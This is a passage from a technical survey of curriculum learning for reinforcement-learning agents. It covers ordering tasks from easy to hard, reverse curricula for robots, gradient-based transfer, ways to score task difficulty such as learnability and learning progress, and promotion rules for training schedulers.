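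Saglietti and colleagues found that a student that saw each example only once learned faster when the examples went from easy to hard. With settings tuned separately for each order, easy-first did best, followed by random order and then hard-first. But hard-first did best when the student's initial weights were large. The order had very little effect on the student's final accuracy. There was no benefit when the teacher used all its inputs, which suggests that easy examples help the student learn which inputs to ignore.

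They then let the student train on the easy examples until it stopped improving, and after that on the hard ones. In this version the loss has only one minimum, and its location depends only on the last batch of data, so the easy phase had no effect on the result. It helped only when they added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in that phase. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Wu and colleagues found no benefit in full-length training, though real networks have many minima, so the order of the examples could in principle still affect the result.

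### A lock with 20 choices

A curriculum can do much more when the reward is sparse. For example, suppose a lock opens after 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the only reward is for opening the lock. An agent that guesses at random succeeds on average once in 2^20 (1,048,576) attempts. Until its first success, it learns nothing, like the agent in the maze.

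As in the maze, we can instead start the agent at the last choice and move the start back by one each time it learns a choice. Each attempt then has at least a one-in-two chance of success. If one success is enough to learn a choice, each stage takes two attempts on average, and all 20 stages take 40. Even at 100 successes per stage, the total would be at most about 4,000 attempts.

The stages have to be small, though. This table shows what happens when we move the start back by several choices at once, still assuming that the agent learns from a single success.

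| Choices added per stage | Stages | Average attempts per stage | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

These totals include all the training on easier tasks, so the saving is a net one. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) analyses almost the same problem, a binary tree with a reward at one leaf, and likewise finds that direct training takes exponentially longer as the tree gets deeper. Its curriculum adjusts a cost budget instead of the starting point.

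The lock is an easy case because it meets several conditions that real tasks may not. We can start the agent wherever we like, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical machine. We also know where the end is. The agent has to remember what it learned. If it gets each of the 19 earlier choices right only 90% of the time, its success rate at the last stage falls from one in two to about one in 15. The short locks must also share their solution with the long one. If the right final choice depended on how the agent got there, practice from an artificial start could teach it the wrong thing.

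### Starting robots near the goal

Narvekar and colleagues trace the idea of moving the start back to Asada and colleagues, who called it "learning from easy missions" in the 1990s. Florensa, Held and colleagues automated it in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for tasks where the steps to the goal cannot simply be counted. They assumed that a simulator could reset the robot to any state, that they knew one state in which the task was complete, and that random actions could lead from the goal to every starting state and back. The last assumption rules out tasks with steps that cannot be undone.

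The algorithm begins with the finished state, such as a key already turned in its lock. It then repeats four steps.

1. Take random actions from the current starting states, for up to 50 time steps at a time, and collect 10,000 states along the way.
2. Choose 200 of these at random as new starting states, and add 100 that were useful earlier so that the agent doesn't forget them.
3. Train the agent from these 300 states.
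4. Keep the states from which it reached the goal between 10% and 90% of the time, and go back to step 1.

Florensa and colleagues tried this on two mazes and on two tasks for a simulated arm with seven joints. One arm task was to fit a ring over a tight peg, and the other was to insert a key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. The arm had to learn to succeed from any feasible position within 40 cm of the goal. An agent that trained on starts drawn evenly from this area reached the goal about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starts very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, the agent also succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Each round used up to 10,000 random steps to generate new starts, a small addition to the roughly 250,000 training steps.

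The agent without a curriculum also saw easy starts. In a large sample of the target positions, the ring was already on the peg in 14% of cases, and the key was somewhere inside the keyhole in 22%. So a moderate share of easy starts in random order was not enough for these tasks. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, because the agent with a curriculum also did far more of its training from starts of intermediate difficulty. When Florensa and colleagues let the starts spread outwards without selecting for difficulty, the agent learned more slowly but still did better than with evenly drawn starts.

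Their experiments also include two clear local optima. In one maze, some agents that trained on evenly drawn starts learned to reach the goal from one side only, because their few early successes had all come from that side and training then pushed them in the same direction everywhere. The other local optimum came from reward shaping with a penalty for distance from the goal. The penalty made little difference in the ring task but considerably hurt performance in the key task, where the shortest route is not the right one. Starting close to the goal avoids this problem because it leaves the reward unchanged.

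Reverse curriculum generation expands from the goal in all directions, even if the useful starts all lie on one side. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that the starts generated in a single round may be unrepresentative, which can slow the expansion or make the agent overfit. They got better results by training several agents in parallel and periodically exchanging the parts of them that estimate value.

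### How practice at one level changes another

Success on the lock depends on easy and hard tasks having something in common, and we can measure how much. Let L_i be the loss on difficulty level i, and g_i its gradient at the current parameters w. One training step on level j, with learning rate η, gives

w′ = w − η g_j.

For a small step, a first-order expansion gives the new loss on level i:

L_i(w′) ≈ L_i(w) + g_i · (w′ − w) = L_i(w) − η g_i · g_j.

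The loss on level i therefore changes by minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Practice on level j lowers this loss when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, because the dot product is then positive, and raises it when they point in opposing directions.

Ding and Ye, who published this derivation in August 2026, divide the effect by what a step on level i itself would achieve. They call the ratio relative transfer:

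Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i).

Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) on easy problems and (1, 1) on hard ones. Their dot product is 2, and the hard gradient's dot product with itself is also 2, so a step on easy problems helps with hard ones as much as a step on hard ones would. The easy gradient's dot product with itself is 4, so a step on hard problems helps with easy ones half as much as a step on easy ones would.

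Ding and Ye use this measure to explain their fine-tuning results, in which the pure curriculum did best only on Sudoku, the one task with strong transfer from hard problems to easy ones. The explanation is plausible, but three tasks are thin evidence. The Sudoku test had 1,000 puzzles, but the other two tests had only 200 problems each, so each score on those two has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Only the curriculum's lead over random order in Sudoku is clearly larger than chance would produce. The better evidence is that their schedule based on relative transfer also helped larger models, raising one model's score in school-style mathematics from 0.673 under the best fixed schedule to 0.875.

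The product g_i · g_j is symmetric in the two levels, so for very small steps, one step on each has the same total effect in either order. The formula therefore gives no reason to put easy problems first. Any benefit from order must come from how the gradients change during training.

In the lock, they change enormously. Suppose the agent has one adjustable score for each choice, all set to even odds, and let J = 2^−20 be its chance of opening the full lock. (Here the loss is minus the success rate, which leaves the products unchanged.) The gradient for the full lock has size J/2 in each of the 20 scores. For the task with only the last choice left, the gradient is 1/4 in a single score. The relative transfer from this easy task to the full lock is therefore

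(J/8) / (5J²) = 1/(40J) ≈ 26,000.

A step on the easy task raises the agent's chance of opening the full lock 26,000 times as much as a step on the full lock does. Both improvements are tiny at first. But each choice the agent masters doubles its chance of opening the lock, and the gradient for the full lock grows with that chance.

Transfer can also be zero. *Actor-Curator* (2026) notes that if an agent stores a separate table entry for every problem, training on one problem does not affect its performance on the others. No ordering of such problems can help. On the lock, shorter attempts help even an agent with a table, because an attempt from the beginning passes through the same positions.

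### Proofs for policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reward, adjust an agent's policy in whatever direction raises its expected return. Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 show that easy problems can make an exponential difference to these methods.

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that, even counting every stage, a curriculum saves an exponential amount of training if direct training takes C^L units and each of L stages takes about C. The stages then take about L × C units in total. The lock fits this pattern with C = 2 and L = 20.

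They then prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can achieve such a saving. The model has to find the right chain of k steps, with about d options at each step, and it gets a reward only for a correct answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, direct training takes at least d^(2k+2) samples, while a curriculum takes at most (k+1)d². The curriculum can lengthen the chain step by step, or it can supply the beginning of a correct solution and gradually shorten it, which is much like moving the start back in the lock. In a small simulation, the model had to discover which 3 of 8 bits determined the answer. It needed 76 samples with either curriculum and 1,600,076 without one.

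The comparison somewhat favors the curricula, which have access to correct intermediate answers or partial solutions that direct training lacks. In the theorem, direct training also gets only one large update, while the curricula get one per stage. The theorem shows that the right subtasks are extremely valuable, but part of that value comes from the extra information rather than the order. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a more modest guarantee for a sequence of tasks, that the final error is smaller when the tasks change more smoothly.

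Easy problems can be just as decisive without a schedule. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a model that sees two scrambled chains of n points and is given one of the points. It gets a reward only for finding the end of the chain that contains that point. If a fixed share of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the chain in time that grows with n². If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proof covers a single-layer linear network under several simplifying assumptions.

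Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, using systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a random mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after a mixture of levels 1 to 10, which included nothing as hard as the test problems. Easy problems still helped substantially when the researchers fixed the training budget, the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, but training on very easy problems alone failed.

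The lock shows how much of the benefit might come from order. An agent that always starts at the beginning needs more than a million attempts on average to master the whole lock. Picking one of the 20 starting points at random for each attempt reduces this to about 240, and going through them in order reduces it to 40. Including the easy starts makes the task feasible, and ordering them makes learning about six times faster.

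A model trained on a random mixture of problems can also learn the easier ones first without a schedule. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a transformer that applies a sequence of operations and gets a reward only if the final result is right. If it trains only on long problems, the gradient is exponentially small at the start. In a mixture of lengths, the model learns the short problems first, and this makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if each length is only a few times the previous one. With larger jumps, the model makes no visible progress on the next length for a long time and then masters it abruptly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit counts. Jumps can be larger here than in the lock because every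 step uses the same skill, so short problems give practice for every part of a long one.

They also prove that supervised fine-tuning can directly learn problems much longer than those at which training by reward stalls. A worked solution provides a correction at every step, so the gradient is useful even when the model would almost never reach the right answer by itself. This is probably the main reason curricula matter so much more in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards than in supervised learning.

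## Measuring difficulty when an agent learns by trial and error

On the 20-choice lock, we can tell how hard a task is by counting the choices left. Few environments allow this, so a curriculum usually needs another way to score its tasks.

What gets scored for difficulty depends on what the designer can change. Reverse curriculum generation changes where an attempt starts. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) changes the goal, so a simulated robot has to reach different places. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) changes layout and physics together. Its agent steers a point through a gate, and the gate's position and width and the ground's friction all vary. The reward also differs between two versions of this task, one that gives reward only at the goal and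 another that gives more reward the closer the point gets.

### Four tasks and four answers

Suppose we can train an agent on one of four tasks next. The agent almost never solves task A, and its success rate there hasn't changed recently. It solves task B 30% of the time, up from 15%. Task C is a coin flip that the agent wins half the time whatever it does. It solves task D 90% of the time, down from 100%.

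| Task | Success rate p | Recent change | Learnability p(1 − p) | Absolute learning progress | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | none | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.210 | 0.15 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.50 | none | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| D | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Value loss is the average squared error of the agent's predictions of its return. The last column assumes that these predictions still equal the old success rates.

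Choosing the task with the highest success rate gives D, which the agent has nearly mastered. Choosing the lowest gives A, where the agent hardly ever sees a reward. Learnability and value loss are both highest for C, where there is nothing to learn. Absolute learning progress is highest for B, and second highest for D because the agent is forgetting it. B is surely the best choice here, with a little practice on D.

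### A ranking fixed in advance

The difficulty score that takes the least computation is a ranking that a person fixes before training. The person has to know the tasks, but the agent doesn't have to attempt them. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ranked tasks for models that act on images along two scales, size (such as the size of a grid) and the amount of written help that comes with the image, in five levels from full help to none. They also checked that the help made the tasks easier. On single-turn tasks, a model averaged 13.5 from the image alone and 31.7 when it also got the key facts in words.

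Sorting environments by a plausible measure of complexity is not always enough. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a planned sequence of six environments with random sequences of six, both unsorted and sorted by complexity. The planned sequence reached 100% success at every training budget. Neither kind of random sequence matched it, and their average success was 63% even with a longer budget. The paper attributes the difference to the structure of the curriculum, but the sequences contained different environments, so the planned sequence may have done better because of the environments it included.

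A fixed ranking also doesn't account for differences between learners. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, trained simulated walkers to cross tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. They used three bodies: a standard two-legged walker, one with legs half as long, and a larger one with four legs. With the best training method, the short-legged walkers mastered a little over 20% of the test tracks. The four-legged walkers mastered nearly all of them, even when their training tracks were chosen at random. A track can thus be trivial for one learner and impossible for another, so difficulty depends on both the task and the learner.

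Part of a task's difficulty stays fixed during training, namely p*, the best success rate that any policy could reach on it. For the coin flip, p* is 0.5, and for a short-legged walker facing a tall stump, it is 0. The agent's current success rate, p, changes as it trains.

Portelas and colleagues also tried a hand-made curriculum, in which a window slid from easy tracks to hard ones as the walker improved. It was the best method for the short-legged walkers. With the standard walkers it led for the first 10 million steps and then fell back, and with the four-legged ones it did worse than training on random tracks. The window stayed on the hardest tracks once it reached them, and the walkers forgot the easier ones. This was a fault in the schedule, and the ranking of tracks by difficulty may have been fine.

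### Counting successes

The obvious way to account for the learner is to let it try the task. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines difficulty as 1 − p, where p is the current policy's probability of success, and estimates p from a handful of attempts. The estimate goes out of date as the agent learns, so it has to be repeated during training.

Other measures of performance are harder to compare between tasks. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) describes a robot curriculum that at first used completion time for each sub-task. Some sub-tasks take longer than others even when done perfectly, and an agent that explored before succeeding looked worse than one that succeeded at once. The curriculum switched to success rate because it runs from 0 to 1 for every sub-task. Average return is also hard to compare when tasks give different amounts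 of reward. Tzannetos and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the agent's value estimates so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

The number of attempts matters a lot. An estimate of p from n independent attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Task | p | 10 attempts | 32 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.081 | 0.046 |
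| C | 0.50 | 0.158 | 0.088 | 0.050 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.053 | 0.030 |

The true gap between B and C is 0.20. With 10 attempts at each, the standard error of the difference is 0.21, so we could easily rank them the wrong way round. With 100 attempts it is 0.07, and the ranking is fairly reliable. Task A can look impossible because the agent may fail every attempt. The chance of this is 82% with 10 attempts, 52% with 32, and 13% with 100.

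A hundred attempts at each of several thousand tasks would usually take more computation than the training itself. One way to reduce this computation is to use the attempts the agent already makes in training. *Learning on the Job* (2025) starts with a rough estimate for each task and updates it as results come in. Another way is to train a network to predict success on tasks the agent hasn't tried, as *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does.

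Some agents adapt to each new task over several tries, so a task that looks hard on the first try may be easy a few tries later. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) therefore measures difficulty after the agent has adapted.

### Neither too easy nor too hard

Florensa and colleagues select goals with a success rate between 10% and 90%, the same range they use in their reverse curriculum. In our example, this rules out A and keeps B, C and, narrowly, D. Since good goals may be rare, a neural network learns to propose them. Each round goes as follows.

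1. The generator network turns random numbers into 200 new goals. Another 100 come from a store of old goals.
2. The agent trains on these goals.
3. The algorithm labels each goal y = 1 if its success rate was in the band and y = 0 if not.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to recognise the goals in the band, and the generator learns to propose goals that the discriminator can't reject.

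For a goal g and random numbers z, the discriminator D minimises

E[y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)²] + E[(D(G(z)) + 1)²],

which pushes its output towards 1 for goals in the band and towards −1 for all others, including freshly generated ones. The generator G minimises E[D(G(z))²], so it aims for goals that the discriminator scores as 0, halfway between. To get started, the generator copies places that the untrained agent happens to reach.

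Florensa and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot with eight joints, which had to reach any point in an open square or in a U-shaped maze. It got a reward only within half a metre of the goal. Averaged over ten runs, the robot learned faster with generated goals than with goals drawn evenly from the whole space, many of which it could not reach. When they added a penalty for distance from the goal, the robot got stuck in a local optimum where it stood still. As a further control, they trained the generator on every attempted goal, regardless of success rate. The goals still spread outwards, but the robot learned more slowly, which is fairly direct evidence that selecting goals by difficulty helped.

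The labels were very rough, because most goals had at most four attempts. With four attempts, a goal falls in the band if the agent succeeds at least once and fails at least once. Task B would pass this test 75% of the time and task A only 8%. Four attempts seem to be enough to discard hopeless and mastered goals. Labels based on three fresh attempts by the updated agent gave only slightly better learning. Only about 20% of the generated goals were in the band, but a resource-intensive method that sampled directly from the band did little better.

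Tasks inside a band of success rates are all treated alike. Learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task, ranks them and is highest when p is one half. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, explain it as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. Tzannetos and colleagues derived it for an agent that makes a single choice between two actions. The wrong action always fails, and the right one succeeds with probability p*. If the agent picks the right action with probability q, its success rate is p = qp*.

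The agent keeps one adjustable number for each action and learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. After a failure nothing changes, because the return is 0. After a success, with learning rate η, the number for the right action rises by η(1 − q) and the other falls by the same amount. Successes come with probability p, so the expected movement towards the best policy is

2ηp(1 − q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p*).

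If p* is 1, this is proportional to p(1 − p). In general, Tzannetos and colleagues propose the score p(p* − p). For the coin flip, p and p* are both 0.5, so the score is 0. If the best possible success rate on the other three tasks is 1, B correctly ranks first with 0.21. But nobody knows p* in advance. Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task in their experiments, and with that setting the coin flip scores 0.25 and ranks first again.

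The derivation also assumes that practicing one task does not affect performance on the others. Learnability therefore measures how much the agent would improve on the task itself and omits transfer to harder tasks, which is what makes a curriculum worthwhile.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict learnability to deterministic environments where the agent either succeeds or fails, which excludes tasks decided by chance, such as guessing a coin flip. Because p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that succeeds with probability p, they suggest using the variance of the return when rewards are graded. But that variance also includes noise, so a task with random rewards would still score highly.

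Tasks like C can arise by accident when an automatic checker decides which answers earn a reward and sometimes makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate, δ. Learning is still fastest at p = 1/2, but it slows as δ grows and stops at δ = 1/2. At that point the recorded success rate is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so learnability computed from it is at its maximum.

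*Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out another way that predicted success rates can mislead. Suppose a predictor can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of question, with true success rates of 0.02 and 0.98. It will predict 0.5 for all of them, which gives a learnability of 0.25, although the true learnability of each question is about 0.02. The paper's method avoids this problem by directly predicting how much the rewards will vary between attempts at the same question.

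### Learning progress

Portelas and colleagues object that intermediate difficulty doesn't guarantee progress, because an agent can get stuck at a middling success rate on a task it can't learn. Their method, ALP-GMM, looks for tasks on which performance is changing. ALP stands for absolute learning progress, and GMM for Gaussian mixture model, a way of describing data as several bell-shaped clusters.

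1. After each attempt, the algorithm finds the most similar earlier track and computes |r_new − r_old|, the absolute difference between the two returns.
2. It regularly takes the last 250 tracks with their progress scores and fits 2 to 10 clusters to them.
3. It picks a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress and draws the next track from it.
4. One track in five is random, so that the algorithm can discover progress elsewhere.

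Taking the absolute value makes falling returns count too, which raises the priority of task D in our example. The random tracks matter because a task the agent has never solved, like A, shows no progress until the agent first succeeds at it.

Portelas and colleagues ran each method 32 times. After 20 million steps, standard walkers trained with ALP-GMM had mastered 39.6% of the test tracks on average, compared with 18.2% for those trained on random tracks. When the researchers raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 5, which made many more of the training tracks impossible, ALP-GMM still reached 34.3% on the original test, and random training 12.6%. On a harder set of tracks with twelve settings, two of which only changed the colour, ALP-GMM reached 80% and the hand-made curriculum 68%. Random training did as well as ALP-GMM for four-legged walkers on the stump tracks, because these walkers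 could learn nearly all of the tracks.

Comparing single attempts would be risky if the reward were only 0 or 1. Two attempts at a task with a constant success rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability. The coin flip would score 0.50 and task B only 0.36. Averaging many absolute differences would not help, because positive and negative changes don't cancel once their absolute values are taken. The walkers' returns are graded, which probably makes the problem less severe.

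With binary rewards, we have to average before subtracting. Even then, the coin flip will appear to change. Between the averages of 10 old and 10 new attempts, the apparent change is 0.18 on average, more than the true change of 0.15 on task B. The apparent change falls to 0.10 with 32 attempts in each average and 0.06 with 100. Measuring progress therefore takes many more attempts than sorting goals into a band.

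This becomes a serious problem when there are many tasks. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (*MAGELLAN*, 2025) trained a small language model in a text-based world with 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. They trained for 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal, so there was very little data for estimating each goal separately. Regular testing gives better estimates but requires many extra episodes. In one experiment, they tested each group of goals 2,048 times after every 1,000 training episodes, so testing took more episodes than training.

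Their own method predicts success from the wording of the goal, so an attempt at one goal also updates the estimate for similar ones. It measures progress by comparing the current predictor's estimates with those of an older copy. Over eight runs, it was the only method without expert help that reached at least 90% success in all four categories of achievable goals. Tracking progress within groups drawn up by an expert worked even faster, partly because the expert had put all the impossible goals in one group. On goals the agent had never practised, the new method's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for estimating each goal separately, which starts every new goal at zero.

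### Value loss and noise

Many agents learn to predict their own return, so value loss comes almost free. If G is the return and V the prediction, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(G − V)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − V)².

The first part is how much the return varies from one attempt to the next, which better predictions can't reduce. The second part is the squared error in the agent's prediction of its average return, which shrinks as the predictions improve. For task B the two parts are 0.21 and 0.15² = 0.0225. For the coin flip the second part is 0 but the first stays at 0.25, so a curriculum based on value loss could keep choosing the coin flip until training ends.

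A common variant is positive value loss, which counts only the occasions when things went better than predicted. For an episode of T steps it is

(1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0), where δ_k = r_k + γV(o_{k+1}) − V(o_k).

Here r_k is the reward at step k, o_k is what the agent observes, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how much weight later errors get. In a task with one decision and no discounting, the score is G − V when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the agent's predictions still equal its old success rates, the average score is 0.255 for task B, 0.250 for the coin flip and 0 for task D, so this variant would not detect the forgetting.

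Researchers usually can't compute regret, so they use positive value loss as a stand-in. Rutherford and colleagues tested it on 2,500 random maps for a wheeled robot, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. It correlated only weakly with learnability and varied so much that maps the robot had already solved often scored as highly as useful ones. A related score, the best return so far on a map minus the predicted return, did not correlate with learnability at all. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicted returns poorly because it could see so little of each map. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of these results.

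*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch on a larger scale, in agents trained for two billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. On the largest puzzles, positive value loss stayed high while success rate and learnability stayed low, so the curriculum kept choosing puzzles from which the agent was learning little. The agent also became worse at predicting whether outcomes would be good or bad.

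Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the curriculum the same and changed the learner. They limited the size of the network's weights and had it predict a distribution of possible returns instead of a single number. Success rates rose and the predictions became more reliable. On the largest puzzles, limiting the weights alone worked about as well as both changes together. A bad score can thus come from a problem with the learner, in which case a cleverer formula may not help much.

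Other papers have changed the score. *TRACED* (2025) argues that value loss captures only part of regret, and adds the agent's error in predicting what happens next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Based on K-Fold Cross Validation* (2022) scores each piece of stored experience by the errors of networks that did not train on it, much like the consistency score for photographs. Noise still affects both scores, because no network can predict random events.

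*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) illustrates the problem with a grid in which half the cells show 200 fresh random bits on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each bit, which always leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have a reason to stay in those cells indefinitely. The paper's remedy is to reward reductions in the error, which is learning progress applied to predictions.

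### Comparing the scores

Tzannetos and colleagues compared several scores after training with each for a million steps. One test was the gate task, with 100 settings and a reward only at the goal. The other was a set of 24,000 puzzles that involve moving markers on a grid. The table shows the average reward, which equals the success rate, and the total number of steps, including any used to measure difficulty.

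| How the next task is chosen | Gate | Steps (millions) | Grid puzzles | Steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, from extra attempts | 0.84 | 17.4 | 0.76 | 34.2 |
| Learnability, from fewer extra attempts | 0.71 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| Learnability, from value estimates | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Recent rise in value estimates | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| At random | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
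| Highest success rate | 0.50 | 17.1 | 0.11 | 22.6 |
| Lowest success rate | 0.01 | 37.0 | 0.01 | 35.2 |

With the same number of steps, learnability based on value estimates achieved about twice the result of random choice on the gate task. On the grid puzzles it led by 0.07, which is within the margins of error. The agent in the first row has the best results, but it used 17 to 34 times as many steps as the random agent, and the table has no random agent with the same total. Learning progress did worse than learnability here, but this was a crude version that counted only increases in the value estimate since the last update.

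Choosing the tasks with the lowest success rate failed completely on both tests, because an untrained agent then gets only tasks it can't solve. Rutherford and colleagues found that the same rule worked well on their robot maps, but only when they removed the unsolvable maps. Half of their training maps were also random, so the robot always had some it could solve.

In their own method, Rutherford and colleagues regularly tested the agent on thousands of random maps and trained it on those with the highest learnability, mixed with random ones. With a single robot, all methods had similar average success rates across all maps, but learnability did better than the value-based scores and random choice on each method's own hardest maps. With the default settings, each round of scoring runs the agent for 2,000 steps on each of 5,000 maps, or 10 million steps in total. This added little computing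 time because the simulator is so fast, and in the single-robot comparison Rutherford and colleagues gave the main methods equal time rather than equal steps. On a physical robot or in a slow simulator, the same measurements could easily take more time than they save.

The choice of score may matter less when every task is learnable. Florensa and colleagues tried choosing goals for the four-legged robot by learning progress instead of by whether its success rate fell within a set range. Learning was very similar, but measuring progress required extra attempts. Their method assumes that the agent can learn to reach any reachable goal reliably, which excludes tasks decided by chance.

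## Deciding when to raise the difficulty

A difficulty score ranks the tasks, but we still need a rule for when to move from one to the next. This rule, the training scheduler, can work without using the agent's results or adjust after every one. Adjusting to results can save a lot of training, but chance results can make the scheduler switch tasks at the wrong time.

### A fixed timetable

The simplest scheduler takes an ordered list of tasks and a number of training steps for each. When the steps run out, the next task begins, regardless of how much the agent has learned.

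In *Target Defense with Multiple Defenders and an Agile Attacker*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2025) raised the difficulty on a fixed timetable while training three simulated robots to keep an attacker out of a circular area. They measured difficulty by the attacker's agility, which is its speed divided by the defenders' speed. For each episode, the researchers drew an agility at random from within 1.0 of an average, which started at 1.75 and rose by 0.25 every 500,000 steps over 2 million steps of training. A control team trained only at an agility of 2.25, and its success rate fell significantly when the attacker in the test was faster or slower than that.

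This control lacked variety as well as order. Agility ranged from 0.75 to 2.75 in the first stage of the curriculum and from 1.5 to 3.5 in the last, so all stages shared more than half of their range. The benefit may have come entirely from meeting different attackers, and there was no shuffled control to rule this out.

A timetable also requires a guess about how long each task will take. Suppose we give every stage of the 20-choice lock the same number of attempts, and the agent again learns a choice from one success. With two attempts per stage, the average it needs, its chance of learning all 20 choices on time is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. With five attempts the chance is 53%, and with ten it is 98%. But ten attempts per stage add up to 200, hardly better than the 240 or so that random starting points require. Moving on after the first success at each stage takes only 40 on average. So most of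 the curriculum's advantage on the lock depends on moving on as soon as the agent succeeds.

### Promotion at a success threshold

A threshold scheduler needs an ordered list of tasks, a required success rate and a number of test episodes. It tests the agent on the current task and moves to the next one if the measured success rate reaches the required rate. The measured rate is only an estimate, so an agent can pass by luck.

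Suppose the threshold is 0.80, each test has 32 episodes, and the agent's true success rate is 0.70. Since 80% of 32 is 25.6, it needs at least 26 successes. The chance of this in one test is

Σ_{k=26}^{32} C(32, k) 0.7^k 0.3^(32−k) ≈ 0.113,

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose which k episodes succeed. An 11% risk may seem acceptable, but the scheduler keeps testing until the agent passes. If the true rate stays at 0.70, the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is

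1 − (1 − 0.113)^10 ≈ 0.70.

So the agent will probably move on too early. Checking a running average of the last 32 episodes after every episode is even riskier, because over the same 320 episodes it includes all ten separate tests and adds more between them.

Longer tests reduce the risk but delay agents that are ready. The table compares three rules over roughly the same number of test episodes. The last column shows the average wait for an agent whose true success rate is 0.85.

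| Rule for promotion | False promotion at a true rate of 0.70 | Average wait at a true rate of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 32, ten tests | 70% | 40 episodes |
| 26 of 32 twice in a row, ten tests | 10% | 89 episodes |
| 80 of 100, three tests | 5% | 107 episodes |

An extra 67 episodes per level usually adds little when each level takes thousands of training episodes. An agent promoted too early will probably catch up if the next task is only slightly harder, but it may learn nothing more if the task is so hard that it stops getting rewards.

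A scheduler can undo a false promotion by moving the agent back down, but it shouldn't use the same threshold for promotion and demotion. Suppose an agent passes one level with a true success rate of 0.85 and starts the next at 0.60, which is a good rate for learning. If the scheduler demoted the agent for any result below 0.80, it would do so after 99% of 32-episode tests, and the agent would keep moving between the two levels. If it demoted only below 0.40, it would send this agent back after fewer than 1% of tests, but would still send back an agent with a true rate of 0.20 after about 99%.

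Thresholds can also be impossible to reach. On a task decided by a coin flip, the agent would pass a test requiring 26 successes in 32 attempts about once in 3,700 tries. Unless the designer adds a time limit, the agent effectively never moves past that task.

### Widening the ranges for a robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes *automatic domain randomisation*, in which OpenAI used separate thresholds for raising and lowering difficulty. The policy for the hand trained entirely in simulation, and no simulation matches a real hand exactly. Domain randomisation therefore varies friction, gravity, sizes, delays and other parameters during training, in the hope that the policy will also work on the real hand, but it is hard to choose how much to vary them.

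The automatic version gives each parameter a range that starts as a single value, measured on the real hand where possible. The scheduler then repeats four steps.

1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its range.
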